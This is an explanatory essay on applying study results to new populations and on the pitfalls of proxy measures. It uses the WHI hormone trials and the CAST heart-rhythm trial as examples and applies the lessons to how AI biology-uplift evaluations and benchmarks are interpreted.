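When somebody quotes a number in support of a decision, it helps to look up its source and compare the people, treatment and outcome studied with those in the claim. The 50 percent figure had been circulating for 34 years when officials used it. The meaning attached to an AI figure can change in the same way within months, for instance if people restate a score on written biology questions as a claim about biological ability, and then as a claim about the risk of an attack. These checks are just as necessary when the number is reassuring.

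Sampling is harder for an AI evaluator than it was for the WHI, because people who want to misuse an AI system select themselves and will look for the version and method that help them most. No study can recruit a representative sample of them, but an evaluator can recruit people with a wide range of skill and record each person's experience in enough detail for others to break down the results later. The WHI deliberately enrolled women aged 50 to 79, so researchers debating timing two decades later had randomized evidence on younger women.

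## Recalculating a result for a different group of people

The WHI's researchers published separate results for women in their fifties, sixties and seventies, so a doctor whose patients are younger than the average participant can recalculate the result for her own clinic. She multiplies the effect in each group by that group's share of her patients, and adds up the products:

*effect in the target population = sum, over all groups, of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)*

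A trial's overall result is roughly the average of the results for each group, weighted by each group's share of the people who enrolled. Re-weighting replaces those shares with each group's share of the people the decision will affect.

The neurologist Peter Rothwell asked the doctor's question in the title of a 2005 *Lancet* article, "To whom do the results of this trial apply?" The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim later worked out mathematically when researchers can compute a causal effect for one population from a study of another, and the sum above is one of the simplest cases. The sum becomes difficult when many characteristics matter, because some combinations of them soon have no participants. Elizabeth Stuart and colleagues instead estimated how likely each kind of person was to be in the trial, which lets researchers give more weight to participants who resemble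 people the trial underrepresented.

### A clinic for women in their fifties

Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues (2013), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes*, broke down the results of both WHI trials by age. The table uses the WHI's combined index of serious events, per 10,000 women per year.

| Age at entry | Combined pill: share of women | Events on placebo | Change with the pill | Estrogen alone: share of women | Change with estrogen |
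|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 33% | 91 | 12 more | 31% | 19 fewer |
| 60–69 | 45% | 167 | 22 more | 45% | 1 fewer |
| 70–79 | 22% | 303 | 38 more | 24% | 51 more |
| Whole trial | 100% | 168 | 20 more | 100% | 4 more |

Weighting the three age groups by the trial's own age mix gives about 22 extra events for the combined pill. (The published figure of 20 differs slightly because of rounding, because it counts years of follow-up rather than women, and because the hormone group was very slightly younger.) If all the clinic's patients are in their fifties, the first row gives the result, 12 extra events. If a fifth are in their sixties and the rest in their fifties, the result is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 22, or 14.

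For estrogen alone, re-weighting changes the direction of the result. The whole trial found almost no net effect, but the clinic would expect 19 fewer events per 10,000 women each year. The trial's average was near zero because it combined an apparent benefit for younger women with an apparent harm for older ones.

### What has to be true for the sum to work

Within each group, the women in the trial and the women in the clinic must respond alike on average, so the groups must account for anything that changes the effect and is more common in one place than the other. Grouping by age may not be enough. Manson and colleagues found that the combined pill's effect on heart attacks showed no trend with age but a clear one with time since menopause. The hazard ratio was 0.91 in the first decade after menopause, 1.16 in the second and 1.99 after that. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of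 cardiovascular disease*, which analyzed the two trials together, found a similar trend for coronary heart disease. A clinic whose patients had reached menopause unusually early could therefore match the trial exactly on age and still get the wrong answer.

Past hormone use may also matter. About half the women in the estrogen-only trial had taken hormones before. Among those in their fifties who had not, estrogen was associated with 40 fewer events rather than 19. The 40 is more relevant to a clinic that treats first-time users, but it comes from a smaller group and is less certain. Women in their fifties can also differ in age. According to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, women in that group started the trial at a median age of about 55, while first-time users in one American health plan started at 52.

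The study must also include every group in the target population. The WHI enrolled nobody under 50, so if the target population includes women who reach menopause at 46, the formula multiplies their group's share by an effect the trial didn't measure.

Finally, the treatment and the outcome have to mean the same thing in both places. The index still leaves out symptom relief, whatever the mix of ages. The published effects are those of being *assigned* to hormones, and many women didn't follow their assignment. *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues) reports that almost 40 percent of the women assigned to the combined pill stopped taking it before the trial ended, and 9 percent of the placebo group started hormones. Assignment raised the share of women who took hormones for at least a year by 82 percentage points.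 Dividing the effect of assignment, 119 extra events per 10,000 over the whole treatment period, by 0.82 gives an estimate of 145 for the women whose hormone use depended on their assignment. If the clinic's patients reliably take their pills, its 12 extra events a year become about 15, assuming that women of all ages in the trial were equally likely to stop.

An uplift study can have the same problem, because researchers can give participants access to an AI system but can't make them use it. If many participants hardly used the system, an organization that plans to train its staff thoroughly may see larger effects than the study measured.

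### Why results for one group are noisy

Splitting a trial into groups leaves fewer events in each, so the estimates can become implausible. In the estrogen-only trial, five women in their fifties on estrogen broke a hip, compared with one on placebo. The hazard ratio of 5.01 would mean that estrogen multiplies the risk by five, but in the whole trial estrogen cut hip fractures by a third. The confidence interval for the women in their fifties runs from 0.59 to 42.91, so their result is compatible with both a one-third reduction in risk and a fortyfold increase.

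A *test for interaction*, which checks whether effects differ between groups by more than chance would explain, helps to prevent reading too much into such figures. Manson and colleagues added a term to their statistical model that lets the hazard ratio rise or fall steadily from one age group to the next, and tested whether that term differed from zero. For hip fractures with estrogen alone, the P value was 0.33, meaning that a trend at least as strong would appear by chance about a third of the time if the hazard ratio were the same at every age.

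A common shortcut is to check whether the result is statistically significant in one group and not in the others, but this doesn't test whether the effect differs between groups. Women in their fifties on estrogen had significantly fewer artery operations than those on placebo (hazard ratio 0.56, interval 0.35 to 0.88), and older women did not, but the test for a trend by age fell just short of significance.

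For the combined pill, the hazard ratios on the index were nearly identical in the three age groups, at 1.12, 1.13 and 1.12. The extra events still rose with age, from 12 to 38, because older women have more events to begin with. This suggests that the clinic could get a more precise estimate by applying the relative effect from the whole trial to its own baseline risk. Twelve percent of the clinic's baseline of 91 events is 11 extra events, almost the same as before, but the range of uncertainty is much narrower. The whole trial's interval gives about 2 to 22 extra events, while the interval for women in their fifties alone gives about 10 fewer to 36 more. This method adds the assumption that the relative effect is the same at every age, which the similar hazard ratios support but do not prove.

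For estrogen alone, that assumption looks doubtful. The test for a trend by age gave P values of 0.02 for the index, 0.02 for heart attacks and 0.04 for deaths. *A Reappraisal* treats these as evidence of a real benefit for younger women and notes that the WHI planned the age comparison in advance. It calculates that over 13 years, one fewer woman had a serious event for every 37 assigned to estrogen in their fifties, with an interval of 20 to 313.

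Manson and colleagues were more cautious. They had run many tests without adjusting for the number, and some would have produced p-values below 0.05 by chance. The three results also aren't separate confirmations, because the index includes deaths and most heart attacks. They accepted that younger women who took estrogen alone had a better balance of risks and benefits, but declined to recommend it for preventing disease. Even *A Reappraisal* concedes that a subgroup analysis is not enough for a guideline. The clinic can reasonably use the 19 fewer events as a best guess, but not as a reason to prescribe estrogen to healthy women.

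### The same sum for an AI system

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to an AI system raises the share of people who complete a difficult task by 2 percentage points among novices and by 20 among trained users. A study in which 90 percent of participants are novices would correctly report an average increase of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 points. In a population where 70 percent are trained, the average increase would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20, or 14.6 points. Applying the study's 3.8 points to that population would underestimate the uplift by nearly three quarters.

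Re-weighting also magnifies noise. If the study had 200 participants, only 20 were trained. If five of the ten trained participants with AI succeeded, and three of the ten without it, the difference is 20 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −22 to 62. The trained group had a tenth of the weight in the study's result but has seven tenths in the new one. Even if the novice figure were exact, the interval for the new population would run from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 44.

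If the study had included no trained users, the evaluator couldn't use the formula but could still set limits on the effect. If 30 percent of trained people succeed without AI, the system can't raise their success rate by more than 70 points or lower it by more than 30, which puts the overall effect between −20 and 50 points. That range is too wide to be much use for a decision, but reporting it is more honest than assuming, without saying so, that trained users gain the same 2 points as novices.

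The same calculation can be done for benchmarks, using types of question instead of types of people. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 5.5 percent were about managing a chronic disease, which accounts for 39 percent of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. If a system answered 60 percent of these questions correctly and 90 percent of all others (again invented numbers), it would score 88 percent on the benchmarks, but 78 percent if 39 percent of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, as in those visits.

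Some important groups contained very few questions. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and just nine of those were in the newer benchmarks, which include the conversational one. Rajkomar and colleagues say only that these benchmarks can't show whether AI systems do worse on the missing topics. Their choice of weights is open to question, because people may ask a chatbot about different things than they ask a doctor. A developer would do better to base the weights on the mix of questions its own users ask.

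### The evidence on experts

Experts are the group most often missing from dangerous-capability evaluations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which LLM assistance did not clearly improve novices' completion of the core tasks. It suggests that experts might benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers. That is plausible, but the trial enrolled only novices, so it did not measure the effect on experts.

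In January 2024, OpenAI reported an early study that included both kinds of people. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on written tasks with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them is weak evidence that GPT-4 helps experts more. GPT-4 is also far behind current systems, and the study is now mainly useful as an example of how to recruit two groups for the same task.

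Anthropic (2026) describes a more recent trial in the system card (a document about a model's abilities and safety tests) for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed.

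The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic also says that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had set a mean below 1.8 failures as the threshold for a notable capability. The model helped these biologists, but their mean was still well above that threshold.

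The company also ran the model five times without a biologist, and these runs averaged 4.0 failures. Five runs are too few to distinguish this average from 4.3, but they give no sign that the biologists' training added anything to the model's work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found something similar with novices. AI systems working alone often outscored novices who were using AI. In that study, novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of four sets of written questions, but this doesn't show how much experts would gain from using AI.

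Other exercises in the Mythos Preview system card suggest that expertise plays a greater role. Ten biologists with doctorates tried to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and graders found no plan that was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists who worked with the model could consistently produce largely feasible plans. But Anthropic assumes that such specialists can produce credible plans without AI, so the quality of their plans is weak evidence of how much the model helped. The specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Several thought that the model helps most where the user knows least, but one objected that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

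A later exercise, with Claude Mythos 5.1, compared specialists and generalists directly. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and asked each team to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, but that specialists were still better at spotting technical details the model missed. Five teams are too few to establish either conclusion, and the exercise can't show which group gained more from AI because no team worked without it.

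These studies provide little of the data needed for either row of the calculation. Estimating how uplift depends on expertise requires testing novices and experts in the same study, on the same task, with and without AI, and only the OpenAI study comes close. The participants also don't quite match the people the decisions concern. Anthropic has one threshold for help to people with a basic technical education and another for help to expert-backed teams. The biologists in its protocol trial had more training than the first group and less relevant experience than the second.

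All of this work ended in written plans or answers. As of mid-2026, nobody had published a controlled laboratory trial of AI help for experts. Anthropic nevertheless judges that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, encourages the company to run larger studies with people and to work with third parties.

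### Whether expert uplift matters more

Some biosecurity writers argue that evaluators should study experts first. Experts can exploit a new ability before novices can, so a test on novices may reveal the danger too late. Past attackers also had training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had graduate degrees in the sciences, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

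But novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder if they had the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. On these rough numbers, the experts' uplift would have to be 1,500 times the novices' to add as much risk. If AI raised experts' chance of success by 20 percentage points, it would add the same risk by raising novices' chance by just over 0.01 points. That is about one extra success in 7,500 attempts, which is too small an effect for any feasible trial to detect.

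But this reply assumes that novice uplift is small rather than zero. An attack requires completing a chain of steps, so help with most of them achieves nothing if a novice always fails at one. In that case, multiplying novice uplift by three hundred still gives zero. The assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to have bad intentions, and would do equal damage, is also only a simplification.

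The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether inexperience stops novices completely, and for how long. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the transcripts of the novice laboratory trial and finds that the AI systems often gave wrong advice. It also reports that newer systems are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, novices may gain much more from a later model, and the warning time that expert studies provide could be short.

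The case for measuring expert uplift is strong, mainly because so little evidence exists and experts may provide an early warning, but it doesn't justify neglecting novices. Evaluators should report each group's result as well as the population-weighted average, because a handful of capable people could do most of the damage, and an average can hide that risk.

Experts are hard to recruit and differ widely, which makes small randomized groups difficult to compare. In a *crossover* design, each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of the experts start with AI. Each expert's result with AI is compared with their own result without it, so a study needs fewer people. However, experts who start with AI may learn something from it that helps them in the task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

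## Checking the measure: heart rhythm drugs and biology benchmarks

A study can recruit the right people and still mislead if it measures a stand-in for the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors judged a group of heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats, although for many patients the goal was to prevent death.

### The reasoning behind the drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have *premature beats*, extra contractions of the heart's main pumping chambers that come before the next normal beat is due. Some patients never feel them and learn of them only from a portable recorder. By the late 1980s, several large studies had shown that patients with frequent premature beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped, as Maloney (1989) recounts in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Many of these deaths were sudden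 and caused by an *arrhythmia*, an abnormal heart rhythm, severe enough to stop the heart from pumping. Doctors suspected that a premature beat could trigger the fatal rhythm.

Two new drugs, flecainide and encainide, were effective at removing premature heartbeats. These beats predict death, so the argument for using the drugs was that they should save lives. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the beats might be a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, and a drug that removes them might have other effects too.

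*Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, from Testing Treatments, reports that a systematic review in 1983 had already found no evidence that drugs of this general kind reduced deaths. The FDA had approved flecainide and encainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also gave them to patients with harmless premature beats, and by April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

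### What the trial did and found

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by a US government institute, tested whether removing premature heartbeats after a heart attack saves lives. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Participants had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them.

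Before assigning anyone to a group, the investigators gave every patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed the beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this run-in, and a drug had worked in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only these patients were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

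The run-in gave the theory a very favourable test because it excluded from randomization the quarter of patients whose abnormal heartbeats the drugs had failed to suppress, and anyone who died while doctors were still choosing a drug and a dose.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results for encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months in the randomized part of the trial, 56 of the 730 patients taking one of the drugs had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The relative risk of either dying from arrhythmia or surviving a cardiac arrest was 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5). Over those ten months, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped testing both drugs and went on testing moricizine.

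The full results, published in 1991, covered 1,498 patients and gave the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Most of the deaths in the second row were from shock after a new heart attack. Nonfatal problems, including heart attacks, fainting and heart failure, were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those problems would have made the drugs look safe.

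The investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. The pattern suggests that patients on the drugs were no more likely to have a heart problem but less likely to survive one. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that would fit. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal already travels slowly and unevenly, and slowing it further can let it circle back and set off the muscle repeatedly.

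*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an interim account of the results, points out that the manufacturers' records on more than 3,000 patients had given no indication of this danger. CAST found it with about 730 patients because it had a placebo group. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly whatever they take, so a doctor who sees a patient die on a drug can't tell whether the drug was responsible. The placebo group's one-year death rate was 3.9 percent, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. (The run-in may be one reason, if patients whose beats respond to drugs are healthier to begin with.) Someone who had only the drug group's results to compare with those earlier studies might have noticed nothing wrong.

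The second phase, CAST-II, tested moricizine in patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), a paper on the design of both phases, lists the changes. The investigators recruited patients sooner after the heart attack, required them to have weaker hearts, and allowed more serious arrhythmias and a higher dose. They also randomized the run-in, so some patients received moricizine from the first day and others did not.

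This last change exposed a harm that the original design would have missed. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who received a placebo or no treatment. The groups differed much less among patients who got through this period, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped CAST-II in 1991 because of the early deaths and because a benefit had become very unlikely. If they had kept the old run-in, they would have had no comparison group for those first two weeks. The Nurses' Health Study could miss early harm in a similar way because it compared women already taking hormones with women who never had.

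### Estimates of how many people died

CAST can't show how many people the drugs killed outside the trial, and the estimates are in dispute. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that, at the peak, the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States, more each year than the total number of Americans killed in action in Vietnam. The journalist Thomas Moore made a similar comparison in his book *Deadly Medicine*.

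Such figures could come from applying the extra risk seen in CAST patients to all 200,000 users, which gives roughly 9,000 deaths in ten months. But that calculation includes many people CAST did not study, who took the drugs for other rhythm problems and had never had a heart attack.

In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested Moore's claim against national death rates. They reasoned that if the new drugs had caused a disaster, death rates should have risen when the drugs came into use and dropped when doctors abandoned them. Sales of this class of drug fell by 75 percent after CAST, but coronary deaths declined steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. They concluded that the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

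This is good evidence against the highest figures and weaker evidence against the lowest. Six thousand deaths would have added only about 2.5 to a rate of 110 per 100,000, and the test could detect that only if the rate would otherwise have fallen in a nearly straight line. Anderson and colleagues also found that the new drugs did not enlarge the market for rhythm drugs, which suggests they largely replaced older ones. If the older drugs also killed people, switching might have left the death rate unchanged. The Testing Treatments estimate covers rhythm drugs in general, so the two sides are partly counting different things. The trial's numbers are solid, but nobody has a reliable national total of deaths.

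### How doctors extended CAST to other patients

*Preliminary report* ended by saying that whether the results applied to other patients was "unknown". The FDA and the manufacturers then urged doctors to stop using the two drugs for milder arrhythmias but left the approval for life-threatening ones in place, since CAST had not covered them. Maloney noted that the drugs were therefore still officially recommended only for patients with the sickest hearts, in whom the risks of treatment were higher.

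Over the following decades, guidelines extended the restriction to propafenone, a related drug, and to patients with thickened hearts or diseased heart muscle who had never had a heart attack. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) write in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* that no relevant data supported this, and that researchers responded to CAST by excluding such patients from later trials, so the data that could have justified keeping or lifting the restriction were never collected. In *Flecainide use before and after CAST*, a review of 453 studies, Li, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that studies of heart attack survivors fell from 6.2 percent of flecainide research to 1.2 percent, while studies of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, rose from 11.6 to 49.6 percent.

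According to Karakasis and colleagues, nearly 80 percent of CAST's patients had joined the trial within a month of their heart attack, only about a fifth had normal pumping function, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. A patient today who had a heart attack ten years ago and has since had surgery to repair their arteries is different in all these ways.

Several recent studies suggest that flecainide is safe in some patients whom the guidelines exclude. In one, 9.1 percent of patients with stable coronary disease who took flecainide for atrial fibrillation died within three years, compared with 19.3 percent of similar patients on other rhythm drugs. The difference may not be due to the drug, because doctors chose who got flecainide and, because of CAST, probably gave it to the patients with the healthiest hearts. Similar evidence from cohort studies once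 suggested that hormone therapy halved heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the evidence "hypothesis-generating rather than practice-changing".

In the largest cohort they review, from Emory University, patients with blocked coronary arteries fared much worse on flecainide or a related drug than on sotalol, with a hazard ratio of 3.80 (interval 1.67 to 8.67) for death or another serious event. Patients whose arteries were narrowed but not blocked, and who had no history of dangerous rhythms, showed no rise in deaths. The evidence is better for patients with rhythm problems of the upper chambers and otherwise healthy hearts, for whom guidelines allow flecainide. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison in which 236 such patients on flecainide survived about as well over six years as 154 patients at a specialist clinic.

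Extending CAST's warning was partly right. Moricizine was harmful, and blocked arteries may well be dangerous even without a recent heart attack. Extending a warning also needs less evidence than extending a recommendation, because a doctor who wrongly withholds flecainide can usually offer something else. The mistake was to treat this precaution as an established finding. Both recent reviews call for randomized trials, 36 years after the result that made such trials seem unnecessary.

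### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

In April 1989, the month the safety board met, the statistician Ross Prentice published a condition for using a proxy measure in a trial, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A proxy is valid if testing whether the treatment changes the proxy is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the real outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods, sets out what this requires. The proxy must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the whole of the treatment's effect on the outcome:

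*risk of death, given the proxy and the treatment = risk of death, given the proxy alone*

If a patient's premature beats capture a drug's whole effect on risk, then learning whether the patient takes the drug should not change a risk estimate that already accounts for the beats. CAST shows that the beats did not capture the whole effect of encainide and flecainide. If they had, the patients whose beats the drugs suppressed would have died less often than those on placebo, but they died more than twice as often.

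Even a perfect correlation between proxy and outcome doesn't meet the condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untreated patient's yearly risk of death is 2 percent plus 0.1 percent for each premature beat per hour. For patients on a drug, it is 6 percent plus the same 0.1 percent for each beat. Within either group, the beats predict risk exactly. Yet if a patient has 20 premature beats an hour, a drug that removes all of them raises the risk from 4 percent to 6 percent.

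*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. They are hard to use partly because checking them requires trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and anyone who has such trials already knows whether the treatment works. Also, a proxy that meets the criteria for one drug may fail for another that affects the body in some other way.

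Thomas Fleming and David DeMets took a more practical approach in 1996 and listed ways a proxy can fail. Their diagram appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

| How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The proxy is not a cause of the outcome | Tobacco-stained fingers predict lung cancer, but washing them does not prevent it |
| The treatment affects one cause of the outcome and leaves others alone | Inhaled nitric oxide raised blood oxygen, but patients with severe lung failure also die when other organs fail |
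| The treatment works by a route that the proxy misses | Beta blockers improve survival after a heart attack, apparently not by suppressing premature beats |
| The treatment has another effect, unrelated to the proxy | Flecainide suppressed premature beats but also slowed the heart's electrical signal |

You can't tell just from knowing that a measure is a proxy whether it exaggerates or understates a treatment's benefit. Judging drugs by premature heartbeats made flecainide look better than it was, but a trial that judged beta blockers the same way would have rejected drugs that save lives.

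### Written questions and laboratory work

AI developers also rely on proxies. Nobody can directly test whether an AI system would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, so for several years developers used written biology questions instead. While AI systems scored below human experts, companies could count the low scores as evidence that the risk was small.

That argument no longer held by early 2025. The *Virology Capabilities Test* is a benchmark of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the virologists who took the test, on questions from their own specialties. AI could also help people without training, at least on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as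 accurate as novices without it.

Many people inferred from results like these that AI would help novices in the laboratory. The inference has the same form as the one about premature beats. The reasoning was that people who answer virology questions well also tend to be able to do virology, so AI that gives novices good answers should also give them the ability.

The nonprofit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. After four hours of training in how to use AI, all the participants worked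 alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only instructions were the goal of each task.

The study had five tasks. Three core tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

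| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The relative chance of completing the core was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' chances by about three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

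Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They devised this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 and about an 85 percent probability that AI helps at all.

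Partial progress points the same way. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group that gets more people past the first step of a task will usually stay ahead at the next ones. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Overall, the evidence suggests that the AI systems of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, mostly in getting started and getting further, without clearly enabling more of them to finish.

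Few specialists expected this result. Before it was known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core. They clearly underestimated how hard the work was. Whether the trial also refutes their forecast of AI's effect depends on whether one compares relative or absolute effects. The trial's interval doesn't exclude the predicted 2.25-fold increase in the chance of success, but the predicted 15-point gain is far above the maximum of roughly 6 points that the results allow. The absolute effect matters more for estimating how many more people could do the work.

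### Whether the benchmark or the trial misled

One explanation is that the benchmark overstated what novices can do with AI. Experts wrote its questions in technical language and supplied the relevant details, whereas a novice has to notice that an experiment is failing and work out which details matter. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for laboratory materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

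The trial only partly supports the idea that laboratory work depends on manual skill that no text can teach. Growing cells is a standard example of a task that supposedly requires a teacher, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it alone. The DNA task, in which AI gave no visible advantage, depended more on choosing the correct sequences and materials, so part of the problem was bad advice.

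The opposite explanation is that the trial understated the danger. Many participants barely used the AI systems they had, and 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show one. Participants could not study at home, whereas somebody determined to cause harm might practise for a year and would not stop after 156 hours. The models have also improved: developers released four new leading models while the study was running, and those it started with are now about a year and a half old.

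Participants who used AI heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used it little, which is some evidence against the idea that participants just needed to use it more. But people chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked for the most help, so this is only weak evidence about what good training would achieve.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and let participants do each task separately instead of connecting them into one working process. A real attempt would face all the obstacles the trial removed, and AI might or might not help with them. The trial therefore used a proxy as well. Its tasks are much closer to the outcome of interest than a written test is, but success at them still falls well short of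 making a dangerous virus.

Prentice's condition helps to separate the two explanations. For the written test, it requires that two people with equal scores have an equal chance of success in the laboratory, however they got those scores. A virologist and a novice with AI may get the same score, but the virologist got hers through years of work that also taught her to handle cells, spot contamination and recover from mistakes, while the novice has only the answers. Better questions would not remove this difference, though an AI system that could watch the experiment and correct mistakes as they happened might make it matter less.

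On this view, the benchmark correctly measured what the models knew, which was a great deal. The mistake was to treat a model's score as an estimate of what a novice would achieve using the model. The trial is good evidence that this estimate was too high for the models and users of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about practised users or today's models. Giving the same novices both the written test and the laboratory work would show how far a gain on one carries over to the other. Repeating this with new models, as METR's proposal for regular trials would allow, would show whether the gap between the two gains is closing.

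### Errors in opposite directions

The proxy in CAST led doctors to miss a harm, whereas the biology benchmark may have led evaluators to overestimate one. Doctors saw clean heart recordings and kept prescribing drugs that killed some of their patients. High benchmark scores worried evaluators, but the danger for novices in 2025 was probably smaller than it looked. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after the trial.

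The two errors also cause different harm. If a developer adds safeguards because of a misleadingly high score, the harm falls mainly on legitimate scientists whose questions the system refuses to answer. That harm will grow as AI becomes more useful in research, but the developer can relax the safeguards later, whereas a doctor who relied on a clean heart recording could not correct the mistake.

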